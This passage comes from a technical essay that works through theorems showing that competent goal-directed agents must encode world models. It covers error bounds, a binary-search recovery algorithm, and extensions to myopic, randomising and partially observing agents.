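The ones cancel, so t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). If k* is below the mean, the same argument works with P(X ≤ k*) and the mirror image of the inequality, a case that the published proof doesn't write out. In both cases,

|k* − mp| ≤ √(mp(1 − p)/(1 − δ)).

Dividing by m gives the error of k*/m as an estimate of p:

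|k*/m − p| ≤ √(p(1 − p)/(m(1 − δ))).

Since n = 2m + 1, one can replace m with (n − 1)/2 to get the bound in terms of goal depth, which is how Richens and colleagues state their Theorem 1:

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

This bound applies to k*/m. For the published formula, (k* − 1/2)/m, one has to add up to 1/(2m).

Chebyshev's inequality holds for every distribution with a finite variance, so it is rather loose for any particular one. In the example with p = 0.3 and m = 10, the exact binomial probabilities restrict k* more than the bound does:

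| Failure rate δ | Thresholds where either action is allowed | Possible k* from exact probabilities | Possible k* from the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 and 3 | 2 to 4 | 1 to 5 |
| 0.9 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 0 to 7 |

Even at a failure rate of 0.9, the switching point still rules out about half the scale.

The bound also contains p, which the observer is trying to find. The simplest fix is to replace p(1 − p) with its largest possible value, 1/4, which gives a maximum error of 1/(2√(m(1 − δ))). With m = 10 and δ = 0.5, that is 0.22. The observer can also find every value of p that satisfies both conditions on k*. If an agent with δ = 0.5 switches at k = 3, p is between about 0.20 and 0.42.

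Richens and colleagues derive a second bound for agents that are nearly optimal and for goals with many attempts. The binomial distribution is then close to a normal distribution, and the Berry–Esseen theorem limits the difference between their cumulative probabilities to 1/(2σ). For small δ, the fraction (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is about 1/2 − δ/4, so k* must lie near the middle of the normal curve. The curve is almost straight there in cumulative terms, and a gap of ε in probability corresponds to about ε√(2π) standard deviations. Putting these together gives, approximately,

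−√(2π)σ(δ/4 + 1/(2σ)) ≤ k* − mp ≤ 1 + √(2π)σ(δ/4 + 1/(2σ)).

The 1 on the right appears because the agent last chooses b at k* − 1, not at k*. It puts the middle of the range at k* − mp = 1/2, so the algorithm subtracts one half. After division by m, one part of the error is at most δ√(πp(1 − p)/(8m)) and the other is proportional to 1/m. The first part shrinks more slowly as goals get longer, but its bound is proportional to δ, so it is small for a nearly optimal agent. The approximation requires mp(1 − p) to be much larger than 1, but in the example it is only 2.1.

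The Chebyshev bound is zero when p is 0 or 1, and the estimate is indeed exact in both cases for any δ below 1. If the transition is impossible, X is always 0 and the b-branch cannot succeed at any threshold from 0 upwards. The agent therefore starts with a at k = 0, so k* = 0. If the transition is certain, X is always m and the a-branch cannot succeed until k reaches m, so k* = m. But an estimate of 0 doesn't prove that a transition is impossible. With m = 10, an optimal agent also has k* = 0 for any transition with a probability below about 0.067.

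### The algorithm

Richens and colleagues' Algorithm 1 recovers one transition probability from the policy alone. The published version raises k one step at a time. The steps below instead use the binary search they suggest, which halves the remaining range with each question, and take the range of thresholds from the proof.

1. Choose the state s, the action a and the outcome s' to measure. Choose a different action b and a number of attempts m, such that the agent is competent up to depth 2m + 1.
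2. Set low = −1 and high = m.
3. If high = low + 1, go to step 6.
4. Choose a whole number k about halfway between low and high. Give the agent the either-or goal for k and note the first action in its policy.
5. If the action is a, set high = k. If it is b, set low = k. Return to step 3.
6. Set k* = high, and estimate p as (k* − 1/2)/m, or as zero if this is negative.
7. Repeat the procedure for every other combination of state, action and outcome.

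The observer can work out the agent's choices at the two starting values of k without asking. At k = m, the b-branch would need more than m successes in m attempts, so any agent with δ below 1 must start with a. At k = −1, a boundary that Cifuentes uses, the a-branch would need fewer than zero successes, so the agent must start with b.

For the optimal agent in the example, the search first tries k = 4, and the agent starts with a. It then tries k = 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and the agent starts with b, b and a. This leaves low = 2 and high = 3, so k* = 3. A search upwards from 0 would also take four questions, but with m = 1,000 it would take about 300, while the binary search would take at most ten.

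An imperfect agent may switch between a and b more than once as k increases. With δ = 0.5, it could start with a at k = 2, b at k = 3 and a again at k = 4. A search upwards from 0 would find k* = 2, and a search downwards from 10 would find k* = 4. Both answers satisfy the error bound, because the derivation only requires that the agent start with b at one threshold and with a at the next one up. Binary search always ends at such a pair, because the agent always chooses b at low and a at high.

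Unlike the proof, the published pseudocode starts at k = 1, so it can never find k* = 0. For an impossible transition, it returns 1/(2m), which is 0.05 with ten attempts, whereas the procedure above returns zero.

To recover the whole model, an observer must measure every transition separately. The environment in Richens and colleagues' experiments had 20 states and 5 actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. With m = 10, the binary search would need at most 8,000 questions. The proof uses the agent's competence only on these either-or goals, which are a tiny fraction of the goals of the same depth.

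The separate estimates for an action's possible outcomes need not add up to 1. In the row of five positions, a move to the right from the middle succeeds with probability 0.3 and leaves the agent in place with probability 0.7. An optimal agent's switching points with m = 10 are 3 and 7, so the published formula gives 0.25 and 0.65, which add up to 0.9. An observer who wants to use the estimates as a simulator would have to rescale them so that they add up to 1 for each action.

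## How accurate must the model be as goals get longer?

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues limits the error in each recovered transition probability:

|estimate − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a given depth and failure rate, the limit is widest at p = 0.5. Solving for n gives the goal depth at which the bound falls to a chosen error ε:

n = 1 + 2p(1 − p)/(ε²(1 − δ)).

For p = 0.5 and an error of 0.05, an optimal agent must be competent up to depth 201, which corresponds to 100 attempts at the transition. An agent with half the best possible chance of success needs a depth of 401, and one with a tenth of that chance needs 2,001. Halving the error takes about four times the depth, just as halving the margin of error in an opinion poll takes four times as many respondents.

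| Failure rate δ | Depth for an error of 0.05 | Depth for an error of 0.025 | Bound at depth 201 | Largest possible error at depth 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 201 | 801 | 0.050 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 401 | 1,601 | 0.071 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 2,001 | 8,001 | 0.158 | 0.07 |

The last column, calculated from exact binomial probabilities for p = 0.5 and the estimate k*/m, shows how much the bound overstates the error. These depths are therefore sufficient but not necessary. An optimal agent's k*/m is within 1/m of p for any p, so 20 attempts (a depth of 41) would guarantee an error of at most 0.05.

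For any δ below 1, the error shrinks to zero as n grows, so an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on very long goals must still have learned accurate probabilities. Suppose p = 0.5 and the goal involves 1,000 attempts with a threshold of k = 550. The a-branch then almost always succeeds if the agent pursues it well, while the b-branch succeeds about 7 times in 10,000. An agent with δ = 0.9 can't choose the b-branch, because its success rate would fall far below a tenth of the best possible.

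However, agents can't easily keep the same failure rate as goals get longer. Suppose a robot gets permanently lost on 1% of its trips back to s, although a better robot would find its way. After 100 attempts it has 37% of the best possible chance of success, and after 1,000 it has about 0.004%. The bound for this robot is tightest at around 100 attempts, where it is 0.08 for p = 0.5, and it loosens as goals get longer. The robot's first actions might still reveal p accurately, since getting lost doesn't depend on which branch it chooses, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

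### Nearly optimal agents

When δ is small and n is large, the error is of order δ/√n plus 1/n. In terms of attempts, it is at most about

δ√(πp(1 − p)/(8m)) + 1.75/m.

The published proof has a constant of about 3 in place of 1.75, but its own inequalities support the smaller figure. For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the two bounds compare as follows:

| Attempts | Goal depth | General bound | Bound for nearly optimal agents |
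|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 0.050 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 2,001 | 0.016 | 0.0019 |
| 10,000 | 20,001 | 0.0050 | 0.00021 |

Making ten times as many attempts reduces the second bound almost tenfold, but the general bound only about threefold. The second bound's δ/√n term shrinks more slowly than the rest and eventually dominates, but for δ = 0.01 this happens only after about 300,000 attempts.

Lu and colleagues derive another bound from slightly different goals. Their agent chooses between exactly k successes and exactly k + 1, instead of between at most k and more than k. If δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

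1/(2(m + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

With p = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and 100 attempts, this bound is 0.008, better than either bound above. But its second term does not depend on m, so longer goals can't reduce it. With δ = 0.1, the bound never falls below 0.031, and the general bound is better after about 250 attempts. This happens because in a long run of attempts, exactly k successes and exactly k + 1 are almost equally likely, so a slightly imperfect agent may choose the wrong one for many values of k. The probabilities of "at most k" and "more than k" differ much more.

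Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67% at n = 100, compared with 5.31% for Theorem 1. This seems to overstate the difference, because their n is the number of attempts, while the n in Theorem 1 is the number of sub-goals. For a nearly optimal agent and 100 attempts, Theorem 1 gives at most about 5.0%.

### Rare transitions

An error of 0.01 matters little if p is 0.5 but a lot if p is 0.01. For an optimal agent (δ = 0) at depth 201, the error bound for p = 0.01 is about 0.01, as large as p itself. The bound guarantees an estimate within 10% of the true value only if the depth is at least 201 for p = 0.5, 19,801 for p = 0.01 and 199,801 for p = 0.001.

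The exact probabilities give a similar result. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent switches at k = 1 for any p between about 0.007 and 0.017. If p is below 0.007, it switches at k = 0, as it would if the transition were impossible. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at k = 0 even when p = 0.01.

The same problem affects transitions that are nearly certain. Suppose one of the maintenance robot's actions works 99.5% of the time. With 100 attempts, an optimal agent's choices give an estimate of 100%. By that estimate, 200 such actions in a row would all work, but the true chance is 37%. Longer goals require finer distinctions because small errors like this accumulate.

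Richens and colleagues infer that an agent with a limited horizon or a non-zero failure rate may need only a sparse model of the more common transitions. This is plausible, but the bound doesn't establish which transitions the agent can ignore, because it limits the error of only one procedure and other goals may reveal more. Suppose an environment contains a rare transition with probability p and another transition that works like a fair coin. A goal could require either one success at the rare transition or seven heads in a row, with a different opening action for each. Seven heads have a probability of 0.0078, so an agent with a failure rate of δ = 0.1 must choose the rare transition if p = 0.01 and the coin if p = 0. This goal has a depth of only 15, and Theorem 1 already assumes that the agent is competent at it. How rare a transition must be for the agent to safely ignore it therefore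 depends on what else is in the environment.

The estimate k*/m is exact, however, for transitions that are certain or impossible, because an agent with any failure rate below 1 can't choose a branch that is sure to fail. This makes deterministic environments much easier to recover. If an observer knows that every action in a puzzle has a fixed result, one attempt per transition is enough. The agent chooses between one failure and one success, a goal of depth 3, and has to choose correctly for the same reason. Without that prior knowledge, the observer can't distinguish a certain transition from a highly likely one.

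### Agents that look only one step ahead

A myopic agent is competent only at goals decided by the next state, such as "Next be in the kitchen or the hall". Theorem 1 doesn't cover such agents, since even the shortest either-or goal used in its proof has depth 3. This left open whether they must also learn a world model.

Richens and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that no procedure can use an optimal myopic agent's policy to bound any transition probability more tightly than between 0 and 1.

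The proof starts with the policy of an optimal myopic agent. For every starting state and every set of target states, the agent needs an action that makes reaching the target as likely as possible, and a list of these actions specifies its whole policy. Suppose all actions in an environment have the same effect, so that P(s'|s,a) is the same for every a. Every action is then equally good for every target, so any list of choices is optimal. The probability of moving from s to s' can take any value in such an environment, so the agent's choices don't restrict it.

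Suppose a robot in a hall presses a red button when its target is the kitchen and a green one when its target is the garage. Red might lead to the kitchen with probability 0.9 and green with probability 0.1. Or both might lead there with probability 0.02, and the robot presses red only because it has to press one of them.

The theorem covers only Next goals, but the same argument works for a single goal of the form "Eventually reach s'". If actions make no difference and every state is reachable, every policy eventually reaches s'.

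The robot's choices still rule out any environment where green is more likely than red to lead to the kitchen. This ranks the two actions but doesn't bound either probability. If the observer already knew that green leads to the kitchen with probability 0.4, they could infer from the robot's choice that red does so with probability at least 0.4. Green would then provide a known probability for comparison, as the urn did in the bets on rain.

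An optimal myopic agent may also need to know how its actions rank for many different sets of target states. With 20 states, there are more than a million such sets for each starting state, and the agent must pick a best action for every one. Theorem 2 shows that this knowledge need not amount to a world model in the sense of Theorem 1, but it doesn't show that the agent can do without knowledge of its environment.

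An observer can learn more from longer goals because they separate the agent's choice from its consequences. In a myopic goal, the first action both expresses the choice and produces the outcome, so the observer can only learn how different actions compare. The first action in an either-or goal only commits the agent to a branch, and the branch it chooses indicates whether it treats p as above or below the observer's threshold.

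### The experiment with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested their approach in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most 5 possible outcomes, so reaching a chosen state was not trivial. The agents learned from random walks of between 500 and 10,000 steps, an average of 5 to 100 tries for each action in each state. They trained ten agents for each of eleven walk lengths.

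They used a simpler procedure than the one in the proof, with weaker error bounds. It first tests whether the agent prefers to aim for one success or one failure. If the agent prefers success, the procedure then offers it a choice between m successes in a row and k failures in a row, keeping m fixed and increasing k each time. The agent switches to the successes when k is large enough. At that point p^m roughly equals (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability of success, and one can solve for p. If the agent initially prefers failure, the procedure swaps successes and failures. Each goal contains only two sequences instead of 2^m. Cifuentes later proved that competence at two-sequence goals is enough to recover the model with an error of order log(n)/n.

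The experiment used maximum goal depths from 10 to 600. These are some of the mean errors in the recovered probabilities:

| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 steps | 5,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.082 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.048 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.046 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.044 | 0.031 |

Longer goals more than halved the error for the agents with the most training but hardly helped those with the least. In every column, most of the improvement came by depth 50 to 100. We would expect this if longer goals let us measure more precisely what the agent has learned, including its mistakes. At depth 600, twenty times as much training reduced the error by a factor of five, close to the factor of √20, or about 4.5, by which ordinary sampling error would shrink.

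Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no useful bound for any of them. Recovery still worked well on average. A small error in an agent's model can cause a very high failure rate on a long goal while adding little error to the recovered probability. Suppose the probability of success, p, is 0.6 but the agent's model puts it at 0.62, and the agent must choose between 100 successes in a row and 50 failures in a row. According to its model, the successes are slightly more likely, but they are actually about 200 times less likely. Its failure rate on this goal is over 99%, yet an observer who estimated p from its choices would be wrong by only about 0.02.

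This example also shows how artificial such goals are. Even the better branch has only about a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of success, so nobody could measure the agent's competence by watching it try. Richens and colleagues instead calculated the success probabilities from the known environment. The either-or goals in the main proof don't have this problem, because the easier branch always has at least a one-half chance of success.

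The researchers also recorded the greatest depth at which each agent's mean failure rate was at most 0.04. The mean error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of this depth, which resembles Theorem 1. But the agents compared had different amounts of training. More training improves an agent's model, which reduces the error and lets the agent handle longer goals, so error and depth would be related even if the theorem were false. The result also concerns average competence, which Theorem 1 doesn't cover, although later theorems do.

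The experiment's biggest limitation is that it can't show that competent agents must learn a world model, because every agent was built with an explicit one. Each agent estimated the transition probabilities from its random walk and then planned with them. The recovery procedure used only the agent's policy, so the experiment does show that a model can be recovered from an agent's choices, even when the agent is far less reliable than the theorem requires.

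### Agents trained without a model

A better test would train an agent without a model until it could handle either-or goals, then compare the probabilities recovered from its choices with the true ones. No published experiment appears to have done this. Lu and colleagues also used an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, but their ten agents again learned a model from random walks and planned with it. Recovery errors fell as goal depth increased for the transitions that passed their competence filter, and stayed high for the rest. However, the filter selects transitions using their true probabilities, so the selection itself produces some of this difference.

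The closest evidence comes from *Inverting the Bellman Equation*. Letcher and colleagues trained model-free agents with a form of Q-learning. These agents learn Q-values, which estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. The researchers then worked backwards to find the dynamics that would make the Q-values consistent with one another.

Suppose an action leads to one of two states, and the rewards and learned values make the first worth 0.9 and the second worth 0.4. If the action's Q-value is 0.8, the probability of the first state must be 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With more possible outcomes, many sets of probabilities would give the same Q-value, so we need Q-values for more goals to tell them apart. In a finite environment with random transitions, as many goals as states is generally enough.

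In practice, far fewer goals could be enough. In Reacher, a task with a simulated two-jointed arm, the agent trained on only four goals, each to bring the fingertip to a particular position. Its Q-values were quite inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model. These policies were nearly optimal in the actual simulation, even for reaching a particular joint velocity, a goal the original agent had never trained on.

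Letcher and colleagues also varied the size of the agent's neural network. The models extracted from agents with higher rewards were more accurate, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. This fits the idea that better agents have learned more about their environment, but larger networks could have improved reward and model accuracy separately.

In a second task, MountainCar, a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill. One agent trained on four position goals and another on four velocity goals. The models extracted from them were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. Letcher and colleagues conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode similar models. But the errors the two models share could also come from the extraction method, which was the same for both.

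These experiments are stronger evidence about model-free training than the 20-state experiment, because nobody gave the agents a model to plan with. But they don't test Theorem 1 directly, because the agents had single-step goals and the extraction used their numerical predictions of reward, which contain much more information than their choices. The method also doesn't work on model-free agents that don't learn Q-values.

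## Does the result hold for agents that act at random or see only part of the world?

Theorem 1 of Richens and colleagues assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the true state. Many trained agents break both assumptions. Popular reinforcement learning methods produce policies that give each action a probability, and a robot's camera doesn't show what is behind a door.

### An agent that tosses a coin

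Suppose an agent chooses its branch of every either-or goal by tossing a fair coin, and then carries out that branch as well as possible. If the best chance of completing the a-branch is F, the best chance for the b-branch is 1 − F, so the agent succeeds with probability

½ × F + ½ × (1 − F) = ½.

No agent can succeed with a probability above 1, so this agent always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5 for any p. Its choices would be the same in every environment, so an observer could learn nothing about p from them.

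The original theorem covers every failure rate below 1, but only because a deterministic agent always chooses the same branch for a given goal. If it chose by an arbitrary fixed rule, such as whether k is even, it would choose a branch that almost never succeeds for some goals, and its failure rate on them would be close to 1. The coin-tossing agent chooses that branch only half the time, so its overall chance of success on the goal is still ½.

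Changing the form of the goals would not solve this problem, although Cifuentes, who describes the counterexample, attributes it to their two-branch form. Two environments could have the same states and actions, with p equal to 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. An agent could toss a coin once, at the start, to decide which environment's best policy to follow. In either environment it has an even chance of following the right one, so its failure rate is at most 0.5 on every goal of every depth. Since the same coin-tossing policy meets this bound in both environments, an observer can't tell from the policy which environment is real, and any estimate of p must be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them. If a failure rate of 0.9 were allowed, an agent could choose at random among the best policies for ten different environments.

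### Agents with a failure rate below one half

Cifuentes proves that randomising agents do reveal the transition probabilities if δ is below 0.5. Let q be the probability that the agent starts with a. Its chance of success is at most qF + (1 − q)(1 − F), and this must be at least 1 − δ times the chance for the easier branch. It follows that the agent must choose the easier branch more often than not whenever that branch's best chance exceeds

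1/(2(1 − δ)).

This cut-off is 0.67 for δ = 0.25 and rises to 1 at δ = 0.5, where the agent never has to favour either branch.

The observer looks for the point at which the agent's preference changes. Let x be the largest threshold at which the agent is at least as likely to start with b as with a. At x, the b-branch can't be too unlikely, or the agent would have favoured a. At x + 1, the a-branch can't be too unlikely, for the same reason. So x can't be far out in either tail of the binomial distribution. Using an inequality that limits these tails more sharply than Chebyshev's when δ is close to 0.5, Cifuentes shows that

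|x/m − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m,

where L is the natural logarithm of 2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ).

In the row of five positions, with p = 0.3, m = 10 and δ = 0.25, the agent must favour b at k = 0 and k = 1, and a from k = 4 upwards. The easier branch succeeds with probability 0.617 at k = 2 and 0.650 at k = 3. Both are below the cut-off, so the agent may favour either branch at these values, and its preference can change at any of three places. A deterministic agent with the same failure rate must switch exactly where an optimal agent does.

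The Chebyshev step from the original proof also works for randomising agents. If one uses x + 1 in place of x, it gives an error of at most √(p(1 − p)/(m(1 − 2δ))), which is the original bound with 1 − 2δ in place of 1 − δ. For p = 0.3 and m = 100, the bounds are:

| Failure rate δ | Deterministic agent | Randomising agent, Cifuentes's bound | Randomising agent, Chebyshev step |
|---|---|---|---|
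| 0 | 0.046 | 0.069 | 0.046 |
| 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| 0.4 | 0.059 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| 0.49 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 0.324 |
| 0.5 | 0.065 | none | none |

At δ = 0.25, randomisation accounts for only part of the difference between 0.053 and 0.085, and the rest comes from the method of proof. The first row shows this, since an optimal agent can randomise only when the two branches are equally likely to succeed. Cifuentes's bound becomes the better one as δ approaches 0.5. For a fixed δ below 0.5, both bounds shrink to zero as m grows.

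Cifuentes compares randomising agents with randomised algorithms, which can often solve a problem using less knowledge about it than deterministic ones. For example, the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers uses simple facts about remainders and some random trials, while the deterministic AKS test depends on deeper mathematics. The comparison is rather loose, because running more Miller–Rabin trials can make the chance of error as small as the user likes, whereas an agent that tosses a coin between branches permanently loses some of its chance of success.

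Recovery also takes more work in practice, because the observer needs to know how likely the agent is to choose each action. An observer who can see only the agent's choices, not the probabilities in its policy, would have to give it the same goal a few hundred times to tell a 55% preference from an even split.

### Agents that do well on average

The theorems so far require the agent's failure rate to be limited on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only the average failure rate to be limited, and allows the agent to randomise its actions.

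The proof starts from a lemma about a single choice between two options. If an agent takes the worse option with probability w and otherwise acts as well as possible, its failure rate is

w × (difference between the two chances of success) / (the better chance).

In an either-or goal, the two branches' chances of success add up to 1. Let g be the margin, the amount by which the better chance exceeds one half. An agent that takes the worse branch with probability w, and makes no later mistakes, has a failure rate of w × 4g/(1 + 2g). In the example above, the margin is 0.117 at k = 2, so an agent that always took the worse branch would have a failure rate of 0.38. At k = 0 the margin is 0.472 and that failure rate is 0.97. An agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on both goals could therefore take the worse branch up to 26% of the time at k = 2, but at most 10% of the time at k = 0. Later mistakes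 would only add to the failure rate, so these limits also hold for agents that make them.

Suppose the agent's failure rate, averaged over every combination of state, action, outcome and threshold, is at most δ̄. The observer estimates each p by adding up the agent's probabilities of choosing the b-branch at all thresholds from 0 to m, subtracting one half, and dividing the result by m. For an optimal agent in the example, the sum is 3 and the estimate is 0.25, the same as with the original formula. For the coin-tossing agent, the estimate is always 0.5.

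Nayebi proves that the mean error over all transitions is at most

2t × (mean of √(p(1 − p)/m)) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/m,

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), and γ is a cut-off for the margin that one may set anywhere between 0 and ½.

The first term covers thresholds where the margin is below γ. The branches there are so evenly matched that the agent loses little by choosing wrongly, so the proof assumes the worst about its choices. These thresholds lie within t standard deviations of the mean and make up a smaller share of the scale as m grows. The second term covers the remaining thresholds, where the lemma limits how often the agent can choose the worse branch. The third term accounts for rounding and the gap between the median and the mean. Raising γ makes the second term smaller and the first larger.

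For example, when γ = 0.25, t is 1.73 and c is 0.67. If the average failure rate is 0.02 and each goal involves 1,000 attempts, the mean error is at most about 0.09.

Longer goals can reduce this bound, but δ̄/c always stays above δ̄ because c is always below 1. A better proof wouldn't remove this limit. Suppose an agent makes the best choice for 98% of transitions and, for the other 2%, treats an impossible transition as certain. Its average failure rate is about 0.02, and so is the mean error in the recovered model, however long the goals are. The original theorem excludes this agent because the agent fails completely on some goals.

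The mean error can also be low when the errors for possible transitions are much larger. In the 20-state environment, each action had at most 5 possible outcomes, so at least three quarters of the combinations of state, action and outcome were impossible. If the mean error over all combinations were 0.02 and the estimates for impossible transitions were all correct, the mean error for the possible ones would be at least 0.08.

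Nayebi also derives corollaries about causation from this theorem. All of them concern agents that see the true state.

### When the agent can't see the true state

In a partially observable environment, each state produces an observation according to fixed probabilities, and the agent can base its choices only on its past observations and actions. In Cifuentes's version of the row of five positions, a sensor normally shows the agent's position but sometimes shows only "FAIL".

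Partial observability breaks the original proof, because an agent that doesn't know where it is can't follow the proof's policy for returning to s. Nayebi also points out that when several hidden states could have produced the same observation, the chance of completing a branch is an average over those states. Two environments with different hidden dynamics can therefore lead to identical observable behaviour on every goal up to a given depth.

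When an agent sees only part of the world, whether the theorem holds depends on whether the agent's goals refer to true states or to observations. Cifuentes keeps the original goals, which refer to true states, and proves that the bound for randomising agents still holds unchanged.

The proof uses an agent that, after its first action, ignores its observations and picks every action uniformly at random. Every state is reachable from every other, so with probability 1 this agent eventually reaches s and takes action a there as many times as the goal requires. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, as before. This agent therefore has the same chance of completing each branch as the best agent that sees everything, and the rest of the proof still holds. By the same reasoning, the original, tighter bound still holds for deterministic agents.

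So the agent need not observe anything at all. But the goals must be defined in terms of the true states, and the agent's success depends on which of those it visits. For example, a blindfolded agent in the row of five positions could move left and right at random while a referee counts how often it succeeds in moving right from the middle. The agent may achieve its goal without ever knowing that it has. It only has to get the opening action right, which requires knowing roughly what p is. It can't have learned this by watching the results of its own moves, so it would need another source, such as feedback during training about which goals it had achieved.

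Cifuentes calls the result counterintuitive and gives two conditions it depends on. The first is that the goals have no deadline. Random wandering can take a very long time. If delay reduced the agent's success, its chances would depend on how quickly it could find s, and the theorem might then be false.

The second condition is that goals refer to true states. If every state produces the same observation and the goals refer only to observations and actions, an optimal agent doesn't need to know any transition probability, because nothing it does can change what it sees. Cifuentes leaves open which transitions one could recover in less extreme cases.

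People usually care about true states. A delivery drone's customer wants the parcel on the doorstep, not just a picture of a doorstep on the drone's camera. But developers can train or test an agent on such goals only where they can check the true state themselves.

### Bets on future observations

Nayebi instead defines goals by observations. A "test" consists of a fixed series of actions and a set of observation sequences that count as a yes. For example, the actions might be "go forward twice", and the answer is yes if the second observation shows a door. After any history, each test has some probability of a yes. This follows the predictive-state representation approach, which describes an agent's situation by the probabilities of future observations instead of by hidden states.

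In each test, the agent reports yes or no before the series of actions runs, and it succeeds if its report was right. The report doesn't affect the environment, and the agent doesn't choose the actions. Competence at these goals is therefore just skill at prediction, which makes it less surprising that they require predictive knowledge. Competence at the either-or goals is also largely skill at prediction, though, since an agent can complete them by acting at random after choosing an option.

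Suppose the average failure rate over histories and tests is at most δ̄, and a fraction f of the tests have a margin of at least γ. By the lemma, the agent's average probability of making the worse bet on those tests is at most δ̄/(f × c), with c as before. For example, if the failure rate averages 0.02, and in half the tests one answer has a probability of at least 0.75, the agent makes the worse bet on those tests at most 6% of the time.

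The correct answers also have to vary from test to test. If the answer were nearly always yes, an agent could do well by always reporting yes, just as a regulator could do well by keeping the tank's valve shut.

This theorem shows that the agent can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, but not that it knows the probabilities. Nayebi proves that even an optimal agent's bets don't generally reveal them. A version of the counterexample uses a lamp in a sealed box. Once the agent acts, it sees that the lamp is either red or green, and the lamp stays that color whatever the agent does. In one environment the lamp is red with probability 0.6, and in another with probability 0.9. Red is more likely in both, so the best bet is yes whenever the all-red sequence counts as a yes, and no otherwise. An optimal agent therefore makes the same bet on every test in both environments.

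Repeated attempts solved this problem in the original proof, because a goal could require more than 30 successes in 100. They don't help with the lamp, whose colour is settled once and never changes. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, assume that the environment can restart, which makes it possible to recreate the same history and probe it repeatedly. (A POMDP is a partially observable Markov decision process.) Under this assumption, they show that any agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must encode a predictive model of how its observations unfold. Accepting a situation close to the desired one, instead of recreating the history exactly, adds only a small error and greatly reduces the number of samples needed.

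### Lotteries with known odds

Nayebi's own solution doesn't require restarts. The agent chooses between betting that a test will come out yes and entering an independent lottery with a known chance of winning. The observer offers K lotteries in turn, with chances spaced evenly from 1/(2K) to 1 − 1/(2K). The observer then estimates the probability of a yes by averaging, over the K lotteries, the probability that the agent bets on the test.

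With ten lotteries, the chances of winning are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. If the lamp is red with probability 0.6, an optimal agent prefers the lamp to six of the ten lotteries, those from 5% to 55%, so the estimate is 0.6. If the probability is 0.9, it prefers the lamp to nine of them, so the estimate is 0.9. The agent's choices now distinguish the two environments, which looked identical under simple bets.

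If the agent's failure rate averages at most δ̄ over the histories, tests and lotteries, the mean squared error of the estimates is at most

2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

To see where the first term comes from, suppose an agent acts as if the lamp is red with probability 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6. It then wrongly prefers the lamp to every lottery between 60% and 80%. This lowers its chance of success by almost nothing near 60% and by about 0.2 near 80%, so it loses 0.1 on average over a fifth of the lotteries, or 0.02 overall. In general, an error of e in the estimate lowers the agent's average chance of success by at least about e²/2. A low failure rate therefore rules out large errors but limits small ones less. With δ̄ = 0.01, the typical (root-mean-square) error could be as high as 0.15 with ten lotteries and 0.14 with a hundred.

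The second term comes from the gaps between lotteries. With a single lottery at even odds, an estimate could be wrong by up to 0.5 even for an optimal agent.

The observer has to repeat this procedure for every history and test of interest. Nayebi also gives conditions under which the observer can recover a compact set of rules for updating the predictions. The main condition is that the probabilities of a finite set of core tests determine, by a linear formula, the probabilities that matter after each further action and observation. Nayebi expects this to hold only in restricted settings, such as agents that follow a limited workflow and can be reset.

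### Why long goals mattered in the original proof

Lotteries reveal probabilities even when a test lasts only one step. Suppose the agent sees the true state, and the test is to take action a in state s and see whether the next state is s', which happens with probability p. If an optimal agent chooses between this test and each of a hundred lotteries, its choices reveal p to within 0.005, even though it never looks beyond the next state.

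This is consistent with the theorem on myopic agents, whose goals contain no lottery with known odds. An agent has to know p when it must compare p with a graded series of odds. Long goals are one way to provide such a series. They build it from repeated attempts at the transition itself, so the observer doesn't have to supply known odds and the agent doesn't have to know them. Richens and colleagues concluded from the theorem that world models become necessary only for agents with several sub-goals over multiple steps, and this conclusion needs a qualification because the series can also be provided in other ways.

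A wrong choice also lowers the agent's chance of success more when goals are long. On a single choice, a deterministic agent with a failure rate of at most 0.1 may prefer a transition with p = 0.5 to a lottery with a 55% chance of success, or prefer a 46% lottery to the transition. The observer can therefore only conclude that p is within roughly 10% of the point where the agent switches, and finer lotteries don't help. In an either-or goal with 1,000 attempts, the same small difference changes the chance of success so much that the agent can't ignore it and keep its failure rate within 0.1. The original bound on the error in estimating p is 0.017 for this agent.

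### What the agent must remember

An agent that doesn't see the true state has to rely on memory. For example, a robot might be on either of two floors that look identical. The left door leads to the kitchen with probability 0.9 on the first floor and 0.1 on the second. If the robot took the lift, it can tell the floors apart only by remembering which button it pressed.

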